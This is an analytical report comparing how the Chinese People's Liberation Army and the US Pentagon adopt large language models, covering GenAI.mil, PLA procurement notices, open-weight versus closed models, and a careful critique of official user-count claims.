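# Generative AI in the Chinese and US Militaries: A Comparison

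## Background: language models and the two militaries

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. Military interest centres on the large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The US and Chinese militaries are both bringing LLMs into their offices and headquarters, and both rely heavily on models that commercial laboratories built for civilian customers.

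In August 2023 the US deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima, a temporary team, to find out how the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) could use LLMs. In December 2025 the department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff can use commercial models. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, publishes no comparable account, so outsiders piece its activity together from purchase notices, research papers and official writings.

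### What a language model does

An LLM writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Its developer trains it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the tokens in a vast body of text well. According to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model ("compute" means the specialised chips and data centres that do the arithmetic). Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but each request needs its own computation, so an organisation with many users needs a good deal of computing power even if it never trains a model.

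Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. An army could fine-tune a general model on field manuals so that it handled military vocabulary better. Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student needs far less computing power but usually remains weaker than the teacher. Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model new information without changing its weights. A search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, and the model receives them as part of its input when it writes its answer.

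Language models can do much of the same work in a military office as in any other. In a message that Joint Base San Antonio reproduced, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the first model on GenAI.mil could help them write documents, ask questions, do research and format content. Search is another use, since militaries have so many rules. The Pentagon's lead office for AI, the CDAO (2026), announced in June that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching Pentagon policy, onto GenAI.mil. Translation matters to both militaries. iFlytek Digital, a supplier to the PLA, won a contract in 2023 or 2024 for a speech processing and translation system, but the contract's title does not specify whether the system translates with an LLM or an older technique.

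The Pentagon's page about the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, a unit that runs pilot projects, lists uses closer to combat, including decision support for commanders, operational planning, logistics, weapons testing, intelligence, information operations and cyber operations. It also lists office functions such as finance, personnel, legal analysis and procurement. The Pentagon expects China's military to use the technology in much the same ways. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, says LLMs would be useful to a military because they can write code for cyber operations, answer questions for decision-makers and tailor synthetic content for influence campaigns.

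The CDAO defines an agent, in its glossary of generative AI, as a program that relies on an LLM to perform complex tasks requiring planning and the use of external tools. While a chatbot would answer a question about a supply shortage with a paragraph, an agent might query the inventory database, compare suppliers and fill in the order. In 2026 the CDAO began a project called Agent Network with the US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters responsible for any war with China, and plans to deploy the first agents for targeting within a year.

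LLMs also produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) listed these among the technology's limits, along with security vulnerabilities, weak testing methods and the difficulty of explaining why a model gave a particular answer. The task force advised leaders to use generative AI only where it suits the job. When GenAI.mil opened, the CDAO said that connecting the model to Google Search "dramatically reduces" hallucinations, but the tool still reminds users to double-check everything. An invented fact in a draft memo leads to an embarrassing correction, but when an agent carries out a series of steps by itself, the same error can pass into the next step before anyone has looked at it.

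### Closed and open-weight models

Developers release models in two ways, and the difference matters more to an army than to most customers. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send their requests to a server, usually the developer's or a cloud company's. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it. Most so-called open models come without their training data and code, according to *Two Loops*, a paper on China's open-model strategy written for the same US commission (Luong 2026).

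Militaries keep secret material on networks that have no ordinary connection to the public internet. An officer on such a network cannot send a question to an AI lab's website, and typing secret material into a public chatbot from another computer sends it outside the military's control. Task Force Lima worried about these spills. It also raised the subtler problem of classification by aggregation, in which individually harmless facts reveal something secret when a person or model combines them.

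An army that wants a closed model on a protected network therefore needs the developer's cooperation to install the model in computing facilities that the military has approved, and to keep it running there. Google Cloud (2025) supplied the first model on GenAI.mil in this way, as a government edition of its Gemini model on a commercial cloud with Pentagon authorisation for sensitive unclassified work. The military gets a strong model and the help of the developer's engineers, but it has to agree terms with the developer. DefenseScoop, in *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026), reported that the Pentagon's agreements with eight technology companies in May followed a contract dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over possible ethical constraints on the use of AI in warfare and national surveillance.

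A military can copy an open-weight model onto an isolated network and run it without the developer's approval. It must then provide its own chips, engineers and security testing, and the model stays the same until someone installs a newer one. These resources are expensive, and Task Force Lima found that even the Pentagon's most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power in 2024.

### The Pentagon and its networks

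The Pentagon oversees the military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force), and joint commands such as the Indo-Pacific Command direct forces from all of them. The services can build their own AI tools. Two early experiments, the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, gave personnel a more secure alternative to public chatbots before the department-wide portal existed.

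The central office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Its predecessor was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon created in 2018 under its chief information officer. A December 2021 memo replaced the center with the CDAO, which reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the department moved the office down a level, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion. It quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the center, as saying that the force would read the move as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. Supporters answered that it brought research and deployment together. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News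 Network in *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let the office move much more quickly. Mapes has an interest in defending the change, and Shanahan was predicting its effects just after it happened, so the office's later record is better evidence than either statement.

The Pentagon runs separate networks for different levels of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified but often sensitive traffic and SIPRNet carries secret traffic; the Joint Chiefs of Staff name both in their standing instruction on defence networks. A third network, JWICS, handles top secret intelligence. Cloud services are labelled on a matching scale of Impact Levels. Impact Level 5 (IL5), the level at which GenAI.mil operates, covers sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers secret data. The May agreements also mention IL7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for more highly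 classified systems. Approval at one level does not extend to higher levels, so an analyst may have several chatbots on an unclassified computer but none on a secret one.

### The PLA and its suppliers

The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The PLA's public goals are to speed up the combined development of "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" by 2027, basically complete its modernisation by 2035, and become a world-class force by 2049.

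The three terms in the 2027 goal name stages in how the PLA thinks about war. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains them as the adoption of advanced machinery, then of networks and data, and then of AI and other emerging technologies. Intelligentized warfare is war at the last stage, in which AI helps to sort sensor data, choose targets and speed up command. The PLA has not fought a war in decades, and Probasco and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that it sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Intelligentized warfare covers drones, image recognition and much else besides generative AI. It remains partly an aspiration, and according to the Department of Defense, the PLA was still working out the theory and doctrine in 2024.

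Several kinds of institution supply the PLA's technology. Its own academies and universities include the Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. Civilian-run universities with close military ties also contribute, especially the group nicknamed the Seven Sons of National Defense, as does the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research body. State-owned defence conglomerates build most of the hardware. CETC makes military electronics, CASC missiles and spacecraft, NORINCO land weapons, CSSC ships and AVIC aircraft.

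Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing the civilian economy into military development. It grew out of Deng Xiaoping's 1978 programme, which pushed defence firms to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current idea in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes a policy meant to bring civilian technology to the PLA and use civilian bidders to put pressure on an inefficient defence industry. Officials now use the phrase less in public, though the goals have not changed. The government pursues them through fairly ordinary means, such as conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks.

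The results are mixed. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. Yet eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state conglomerates or research institutions tied to defence, and contracts for state-owned firms averaged about $747,000, against $170,000 for firms that reported no state ownership. Many of the latter almost certainly have informal ties to the state, and the researchers could not tell whether the policy had caused the pattern. Their count covers all kinds of AI, including language models.

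Such notices come from the PLA's public procurement portal, where units advertise only unclassified purchases. Units describe what they want in procurement notices and name the winning supplier in award notices. Probasco and colleagues, who read the requests from the same two years, found mostly small budgets and short deadlines, often of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished systems. The requests they studied are no longer online.

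### The model makers

The most relevant American laboratories are Google (Gemini), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), xAI (Grok) and Anthropic (Claude). All four keep their best models closed. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have military or government editions on GenAI.mil, where staff can get "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force's Personnel Center. SpaceX absorbed xAI in early 2026, so when SpaceX appears on a Pentagon list of AI suppliers, Grok is the reason.

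On the Chinese side, DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones on a far smaller budget, and its name has since appeared in PLA purchase notices. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family, from which outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants by the time Luong wrote. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. MiniMax makes models of the same name and is listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spin-off now known internationally as Z.ai, makes GLM. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

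These Chinese laboratories mostly publish their weights. Luong attributes this partly to Beijing's support for open development and partly to the shortage of advanced chips, which encourages sharing and efficiency. Luong leaves open whether the practice began as a strategy or as a way of coping. American laboratories spent heavily on ever larger models and had strong reason to keep them private. But OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and Reflection, a start-up among the Pentagon's eight suppliers, specialises in open models. Still, in general, the PLA can download most of China's leading models, while the Pentagon has to sign contracts for America's.

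### Five dimensions of comparison

The two forces can be compared on five dimensions. Use covers how many people work with the models, how often and for what. Access concerns which laboratories will supply a force, on what terms, and how far the models it can get trail frontier models, the most capable in existence. Computing power limits how many people can use a model at once and whether a force can adapt one for itself. Security approval, or accreditation, is the formal decision that a system is secure enough to hold information of a given sensitivity, and it determines whether a model reaches the networks on which commanders plan operations. Institutional speed is the time between a new model's release and its availability to the people meant to use it. A force can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, the PLA can use a model with freely available weights without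 negotiating with its maker, but this does not increase its supply of chips.

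## What counts as military adoption

People use the word "adoption" for almost anything a military does with a new technology, from a major's article about chatbots to a tool that thousands of clerks use every day. Comparing two militaries requires finer distinctions, because there are roughly seven steps between the first idea and a real change in military work, and evidence for one step is weak evidence for the next.

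| Step | What has happened | Where the evidence usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Officers or researchers discuss what a tool could do | Journal articles, patents, speeches |
| Requesting | A unit asks suppliers for the tool | Procurement notices |
| Awarding | The unit chooses a supplier | Award notices |
| Piloting | A small group tries the tool | Test results, interviews |
| Making available | Ordinary staff can open it on an approved network | Launch announcements |
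| Routine use | Staff rely on it for regular work | Login records, counts of frequent users |
| Measured effect | Someone has compared the work with and without the tool | Trials, audits |

Armies do not always go through these stages in order. An engineer can download an open-weight model and try it on servers the unit already owns, so piloting can begin without a request or an award. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites an interview in which a senior figure at the Shenyang aircraft design institute said his team was using DeepSeek. He had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. His employer is AVIC, the state aircraft maker, so his remark is evidence about the defence industry and only indirectly about the PLA.

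Daily use of a chatbot is routine use whether the users are one headquarters section or the whole Navy. A claim about adoption therefore needs to state the number of people involved as well as the step reached.

### Capability, spending and availability

A country's AI capability, meaning what its laboratories can build, limits what its military could adopt but does not show what it has adopted. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described an American laboratory's test of Zhipu's newest open-weight model. The laboratory found that the model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as a US model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, including the PLA, but the test does not show whether any soldier has ever run it.

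The same gap exists on the American side. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, but the Pentagon did not announce ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil until August 2026 (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

Spending can overstate or understate adoption. The Jamestown Foundation found that 100 Trust, a private computer company in Shanxi, appeared to earn much of its revenue from defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of renminbi. Those contracts supplied servers, but they are not evidence of which models the servers run or who uses them. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so a unit with spare hardware could use the model heavily and hardly any of that use would appear in a budget.

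Availability is easy to mistake for use because its figures are the largest. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all 3 million of the department's personnel "now have the power" to create their own AI assistants, but hardly anyone had tried the tool at that point. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon science official, doubted that the whole workforce would ever use generative AI, because the department employs many mechanics and "people turning wrenches".

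### What each kind of evidence can show

Official user counts are the best available evidence of routine use, because a platform's operator can count the people who log in. But the Pentagon officials who release the counts for GenAI.mil are also promoting it. Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, have championed the platform, and Glassman told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into it.

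Adoption figures depend heavily on which people are counted. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day, according to Harper. A Google-sponsored page on Defense One, *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, called the 1.7 million "daily users". In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) had also described 1.5 million people as daily users, though that number fits the running total at the time much better. In the same week as Mazol's remarks, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total since the portal's launch. Officials may have been counting different things. Logins also do not show what people asked for or whether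 they could use the answer.

PLA purchase notices are good evidence of what the military requests and which contracts it awards. The units that write them want bids, often from companies that have never worked for the military, so they have reason to describe accurately what they want. This makes the notices unusually revealing for such a secretive institution. But they leave out secret purchases, and among more than 9,000 requests, Probasco and colleagues found none for a major weapons system. The researchers also defined "AI-related" broadly, including data management systems and virtual reality equipment. They cautioned that some of the cyber projects they counted might not involve AI, and that the requests do not show whether any supplier delivered a workable system. Even after an award, the supplier may deliver late or deliver something nobody uses.

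The analysts who read the notices also have policy aims. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick argued for tighter limits on chip exports in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, shortly before a House committee was due to discuss bills on the subject. Both work at the Georgetown centre that produced the study of 9,000 requests, and they know these documents well. They wrote that the PLA "is deploying" Chinese models, but a few paragraphs later they wrote that public notices do not allow "comprehensive claims" about adoption. The second statement fits their evidence better, since the documents they described were requests. Their account of what units asked for is still valuable, even to a reader who doesn't accept the claim about deployment.

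Military journal articles are mostly evidence of writing, and sometimes of piloting when they describe an experiment. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese articles on military AI and studied closely the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA personnel wrote only 20 of the 59, and the rest came from defence-industry researchers, civilian academics and authors without a clear affiliation. Authors outside the PLA may not know what it has built, and those inside may not be allowed to discuss it. Criticising the PLA in print can damage a career, and censors can remove articles, so published views may be more positive than private ones. Even so, many authors in the study thought that China trailed the United States. They were writing for other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to deceive foreigners, and Bresnick treats their complaints as a useful guide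 to Chinese debates.

His articles date from 2020 to 2022, before the PLA had much to say about chatbots. The Jamestown Foundation found a similar mixture in 2025 papers about DeepSeek. Researchers linked to the National University of Defense Technology said the model took about 40 percent less energy to train than GPT-4-class models. Others complained of delays, results they could not reproduce, and tactical suggestions that assigned targets too aggressively. Such papers show that some researchers have tested the model, or at least studied it closely, but not that any combat unit has it. Patents are even weaker evidence, because inventors can patent methods that no army ever uses and governments can keep sensitive military inventions secret.

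Journalists can learn about steps in adoption that documents miss, because they can ask users what they do. But they also write for readers who want news, and a headline has little room to distinguish an experiment from a working system. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI systems meant to advance defence capabilities. Those systems would still have to be tested, bought and approved for security before troops could use them.

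Foreign governments have intelligence agencies, so they can in principle learn more than others outside the PLA about how far adoption has gone, but the public seldom gets to examine their evidence. The two House committees attached a classified annex to their November 2026 report, which also said that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. A visit is weaker evidence of adoption than a request. The committees' purpose also shaped what they looked for. Their release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), was mainly about American businesses, and military purchases helped the chairmen argue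 for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work.

### The request for a cyber range with DeepSeek

A cyber range is a closed training environment in which staff practise on computer systems. McFaul and Bresnick found that a PLA unit in Anhui Province published a procurement notice for one in March 2025. The unit wanted it to work with DeepSeek and other large models, and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. The House committees cited a notice dated 10 July that also specified DeepSeek for a military cyber range. That notice contained the same two phrases, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the committees' findings.

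The shared phrases suggest that the two notices belong to one project. The unit might have advertised again after failing to find a supplier, or moved on to a later stage of the same purchase. But PLA notices for separate projects can also resemble each other. Probasco and colleagues found several requests for base-security systems with "strikingly similar" requirements. IANS gave neither a year nor a place for the July notice, so it could have followed the Anhui notice by four months or by sixteen. No published source appears to settle the question, so it would be unwise to count the two notices as evidence of two ranges.

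In either case the PLA had reached the request stage. Neither McFaul and Bresnick nor IANS mentioned a contract award, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. A finished cyber range would be evidence of AI in training, but the PLA could own one without using a language model against a real network. If the PLA had used DeepSeek in an actual intrusion, its portal for unclassified purchases would probably not show it.

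The press almost immediately reported the request as use. The day after the committees published, ChinaTechNews ran *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a reworked agency story. It opened by describing China's military as "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training exercises, but the evidence in the next sentence was that the military had "sought" servers able to run them.

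### The 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil

American officials also make large claims, and they have better data to support them. On 10 March 2026, Google vice president Kelly announced Agent Designer, a feature of GenAI.mil that lets staff build agents without writing code (*Gemini for Government*, 2026). By mid-April, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026).

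The 103,000 figure counts agents created, and creating one takes little effort. Someone who builds three agents during a training course and never opens them again adds three to the total. Session counts are a better guide to use. TechRadar explained that a session is a single use of an agent by one user, so 1.1 million sessions across 103,000 agents comes to about eleven uses each. TechRadar also put the daily rate at around 25,000 sessions, so the average agent ran about once every four days. Use varies widely around that average, since staff can run a popular agent thousands of times while a specialised one goes unused. Many of the most popular agents handled repetitive staff duties, such as drafting after-action reports.

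The rate looks modest relative to the size of the workforce. Glassman said in April that the portal had 1.2 million users. Even if a different person had started each of the 25,000 daily sessions, only about one user in fifty would have run an agent on a given day. That was a respectable start for a tool five weeks old, and use may have grown a lot since. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later page sponsored by Google, counts more than half a million custom agents and describes them as "deployed". The number of sessions or regular users in the same period would be a better measure of use.

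It is also hard to tell how much of the use was voluntary. Glassman said that staff were encouraged to use the platform and "pressurized to use it", while the department was short of people who had left through a resignation programme and was dealing with a war with Iran. Staff in that position may use a tool because it helps or because their superiors are tracking usage.

So the figures establish that the tool was available and that some staff used it, perhaps routinely, but not that it had an effect. At a conference in June, Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that might take five hours of staff time instead of 200, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Glassman said a short-handed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years, though he did not identify the report. To measure the effect, the department would have to time comparable reports written with and without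 the tool and have someone check both sets for errors. Glassman did not expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to working out what Microsoft Word had saved over typewriters. The comparison is fair, and it implies that the department's statistics could look the same whether the effect was large or negligible.

### The Pentagon's report on China

In the December 2025 edition of the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military, officials wrote that China's "commercial and academic AI sectors" had made progress on LLMs in 2024 and narrowed the gap with the leading American models, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*. That assessment is about Chinese companies and universities. The officials wrote that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to bring private-sector advances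 into military systems, but the PLA may not have acted on it. They added that Beijing had continued to invest in AI for drones, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns, though investment alone does not show that the military is using the technology.

The officials probably chose these words carefully, since they have access to intelligence that outside researchers never see. They also work for a department that seeks money from Congress, and a formidable rival helps its case. Noury (2025) gives their general message in its headline, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, and the officials called China's recent buildup "historic". The department's interest in funding doesn't make the sentence about LLMs wrong, but the officials did not write that the PLA has caught up with the US military in using LLMs.

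The assessment also describes 2024, so it leaves out DeepSeek's R1 and anything the PLA has done since. The department released the 2025 edition on December 23, 2025, and a 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Comparing like with like

Public evidence about the PLA is most plentiful for writing, requesting and awarding. Evidence about the Pentagon is most plentiful for availability and use, because its officials announce launches and user totals. Comparing a PLA purchase notice with a GenAI.mil user count would therefore make the United States look ahead even if the PLA had just as many users but didn't publish the number. A fair comparison takes one step at a time, comparing requests with requests, pilots with pilots and daily users with daily users. If one military publishes nothing about a step, its position on that step should be treated as unknown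 rather than as zero.

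## How widely the US military uses generative AI

According to the Pentagon, more than half of the people who work for it have used a commercial language model on a military network, and about one in six do so nearly every day. Most of the documented use is office work. Intelligence and operations staff also use language models, but outsiders know much less about how they do so. The department reached this level of use in about three years, through a task force, two chatbots that the services built, and the commercial portal GenAI.mil.

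### Task Force Lima and the services' own chatbots

Units across the Defense Department were already experimenting with generative AI when Task Force Lima began work in August 2023, and part of its job was to bring those efforts together. Its staff reviewed hundreds of workflows and sorted them into 15 areas where a model might help, including command decisions, intelligence, personnel and procurement.

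In its summary of the work, the CDAO was hopeful about the uses of generative AI but much less so about the department's readiness. Many pilot projects depended on unusually knowledgeable leaders who could work directly with commercial developers. Procurement rules written for hardware slowed purchases, and security approval was too slow to keep up with the technology. The CDAO advised the department to rely on commercial products and limit its own research to military tasks those products could not handle. It also wanted the services to expand their in-house chatbots quickly.

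The task force closed in December 2024, as the CDAO had recommended, and permanent offices took over its work. The department then set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with $100 million. Spread evenly over the 15 areas, that would be less than $7 million each, enough for trials but far too little for a service that millions of people could use. The cell does not seem to have published results, so its effect on everyday use is hard to judge.

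The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) opened NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the unclassified network it ran on, in June 2024. AFRL's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* describes it as an experiment that could help with correspondence, background papers and code at no extra cost to units. The laboratory never disclosed which publicly available models it adapted, though they reportedly included Gemini and Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and 700,000 people from across the department had used it by the time it closed.

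A Space Force procurement team gave the best account of working with NIPRGPT in a 2025 article in Defense Acquisition, a magazine for Defense Department buyers. The team spent two weeks fitting the chatbot into its routines. The chatbot wrote entries for the team's task-tracking software, and it wrote code that automated some chores, including jobs that had once needed two or three people. But the office's systems could not connect to the model, so someone had to copy out the code and find and correct its mistakes by hand, partly in WordPad. The team members were enthusiasts describing their own success, and they did not run a controlled comparison.

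The Army built its own chatbot, CamoGPT, and in April 2025 blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT from its networks over security concerns. Some AI companies also complained that the Air Force was wasting money on something they already sold. The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT during 2026, but after GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, it moved the date up to December 31. Users had three weeks to move their work. The Air Force gave them no export tool and did not say clearly what would happen to their stored files, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The Army kept its earlier tools running.

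### What people do with GenAI.mil

Most staff first encountered GenAI.mil through a pop-up on their office computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI". Some in one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent it. Hegseth ordered everyone to log in, learn the tool and work it into their routines immediately, but the department had not issued comprehensive guides or provided formal training.

Most of the early uses of GenAI.mil that service members described in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* were clerical, such as writing award nominations, emails, memos, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal used it to draft his company's standard operating procedures from an outline and the points he wanted covered, and said the result included things he had not considered. A reservist asked for 60-day training plans and got usable drafts that lacked the Army's doctrinal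 vocabulary and contained some "AI slop". Some service members had already used public chatbots for this kind of work. The portal's advantage was that it accepted sensitive unclassified material, which much of a military office's work involves.

Others disliked the tool. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit decided not to use it until someone told him which jobs it was for. One defence official said people were "furious" that it did less than NIPRGPT, and thought CamoGPT and AskSage, another existing military tool, were more secure and had more functions. The same official objected that the model drew on stored web pages by default. Users could switch this off, but few would know to look for the setting. The CDAO had presented the link to Google Search as a protection against hallucinations, but this official thought uncontrolled web material was "catastrophic for accuracy" in work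 that needs verifiable sources. Both could be right, since a web search helps with general facts but may do harm when the only correct answer is in a particular military manual.

These interviews took place in the portal's first ten days, mostly with people who asked for anonymity, so they show the range of opinion and not how common each view was. Within two months, every service except the Coast Guard had chosen the portal as its standard tool, and the Navy made it the "mandated platform", as DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported in February. The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was building its own chatbot. Staff have been able to build agents on the portal since March, and ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there at the end of August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise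 genAI portal*.

A dedicated team now helps units find uses for the portal. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes the team's work on the routines of the 82nd Airborne Division and its higher headquarters, the XVIII Airborne Corps. Both are combat formations, but in June Michael distinguished the portal's use from combat, saying the department was "not talking about the warfighters in Central Command" but about "the average employee". His example of a simple use was writing a job description.

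Training has lagged behind access. Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for courses and that there was a waiting list. He put the number of users at the time at 1.5 million, or about thirty for every person signed up. In July, the Marine Corps' AI lead said the portal's further spread would still depend on training, leadership and practical examples, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

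### Counting the users

Officials have given at least eight figures for the number of GenAI.mil users in 2026, each through a speech, a press office or a social media post. *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (CDO Magazine, 2026) took its numbers from a Pentagon LinkedIn post. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported the figure officials gave at the start of July.

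| Date in 2026 | Figure | What officials said it counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| April | 1.2 million | Discrete users | DefenseScoop |
| May | 1.3 million | Users | CDO Magazine |
| Mid-June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| June | 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the portal | CDAO |
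| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | Personnel who "have used" the portal | Harper |
| Late September | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Most of these figures fit a running total of everyone who has ever logged in. That total reached 1.1 million in eight weeks, rose slowly through the spring, and then grew by about 400,000 between late May and early July. The jump could be real, or the spring figures could have been out of date when officials gave them.

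The word "daily" in the June reports came from Michael. At the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, he said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. The May figures make this very hard to believe. The Pentagon had counted more than 57 million prompts (typed requests) from 1.3 million users, or about 44 each since December. Most of those users had joined by early February, so the average person was sending two or three a week. Someone who relied on a chatbot every day could easily send 44 prompts in a week or two.

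The portal had been open for about 118 weekdays, so 57 million prompts is roughly half a million per weekday. If 1.5 million people had used it daily in mid-June, they would have sent at least 1.5 million prompts a day, three times the average. Use was growing, so the rate in May was probably above average, but it is unlikely to have reached three times the average by mid-June. Michael was speaking off the cuff and probably described the total number of users to date as daily users.

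The May numbers are also uncertain. CDO Magazine reported 870,000 sessions with agents, fewer than the 1.1 million that other reports gave for mid-April. Either the two counts define a session differently or part of the post was several weeks old. If the prompt count was old too, the true daily rate was somewhat higher, but not high enough to support the claim of 1.5 million daily users.

Mazol's September figure of about half a million near-daily users, whom he called "power users", is a better guide to regular use. Harper reported that he introduced it with "I would say", so it is an estimate, and he did not say how much use counts as heavy. The May count of half a million prompts per weekday would have given each of these people only one prompt a day, with none left for anyone else. So either heavy use grew a great deal over the summer, or many of the half million use the portal less than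 "power user" suggests.

Mazol put the workforce at 3 million. By that count, 57 percent had tried the portal by September and 17 percent used it heavily. Michael put it at 3.5 million, which lowers those shares to 49 and 14 percent. The officials may have counted different numbers of contractors, who can also use the portal. By either count, about 29 percent of those who had tried the portal became heavy users.

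The weekly figure of more than 2 million, from the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, is the hardest to reconcile with the others because it exceeds Mazol's all-time total. Mazol may have been repeating an old number. Officials had already given almost 1.7 million at the start of July, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported 1.7 million again on September 1, just as ChatGPT and Grok arrived. The new models could have brought in several hundred thousand people by the time Stanley spoke.

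Even so, two million users in one week would mean that about two-thirds of the workforce had logged in that week, and that hardly anyone who had ever tried the portal had stopped using it. That would be surprising in a workforce with so many mechanics. Stanley's figure could count each person once for every model they opened, so that someone comparing Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok was counted three times. It could also count visits. Without a published definition, 1.7 million is the safer figure for people who have ever used the portal, and half a million is the best available estimate of regular users.

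### How much of the growth was new

According to Michael, a Pentagon official, 80,000 people in the department were using AI when GenAI.mil opened, and 1.5 million were using it six months later. Rogelberg (2026) calculated the increase as 1,775% in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* and noted that users were still less than half of the workforce.

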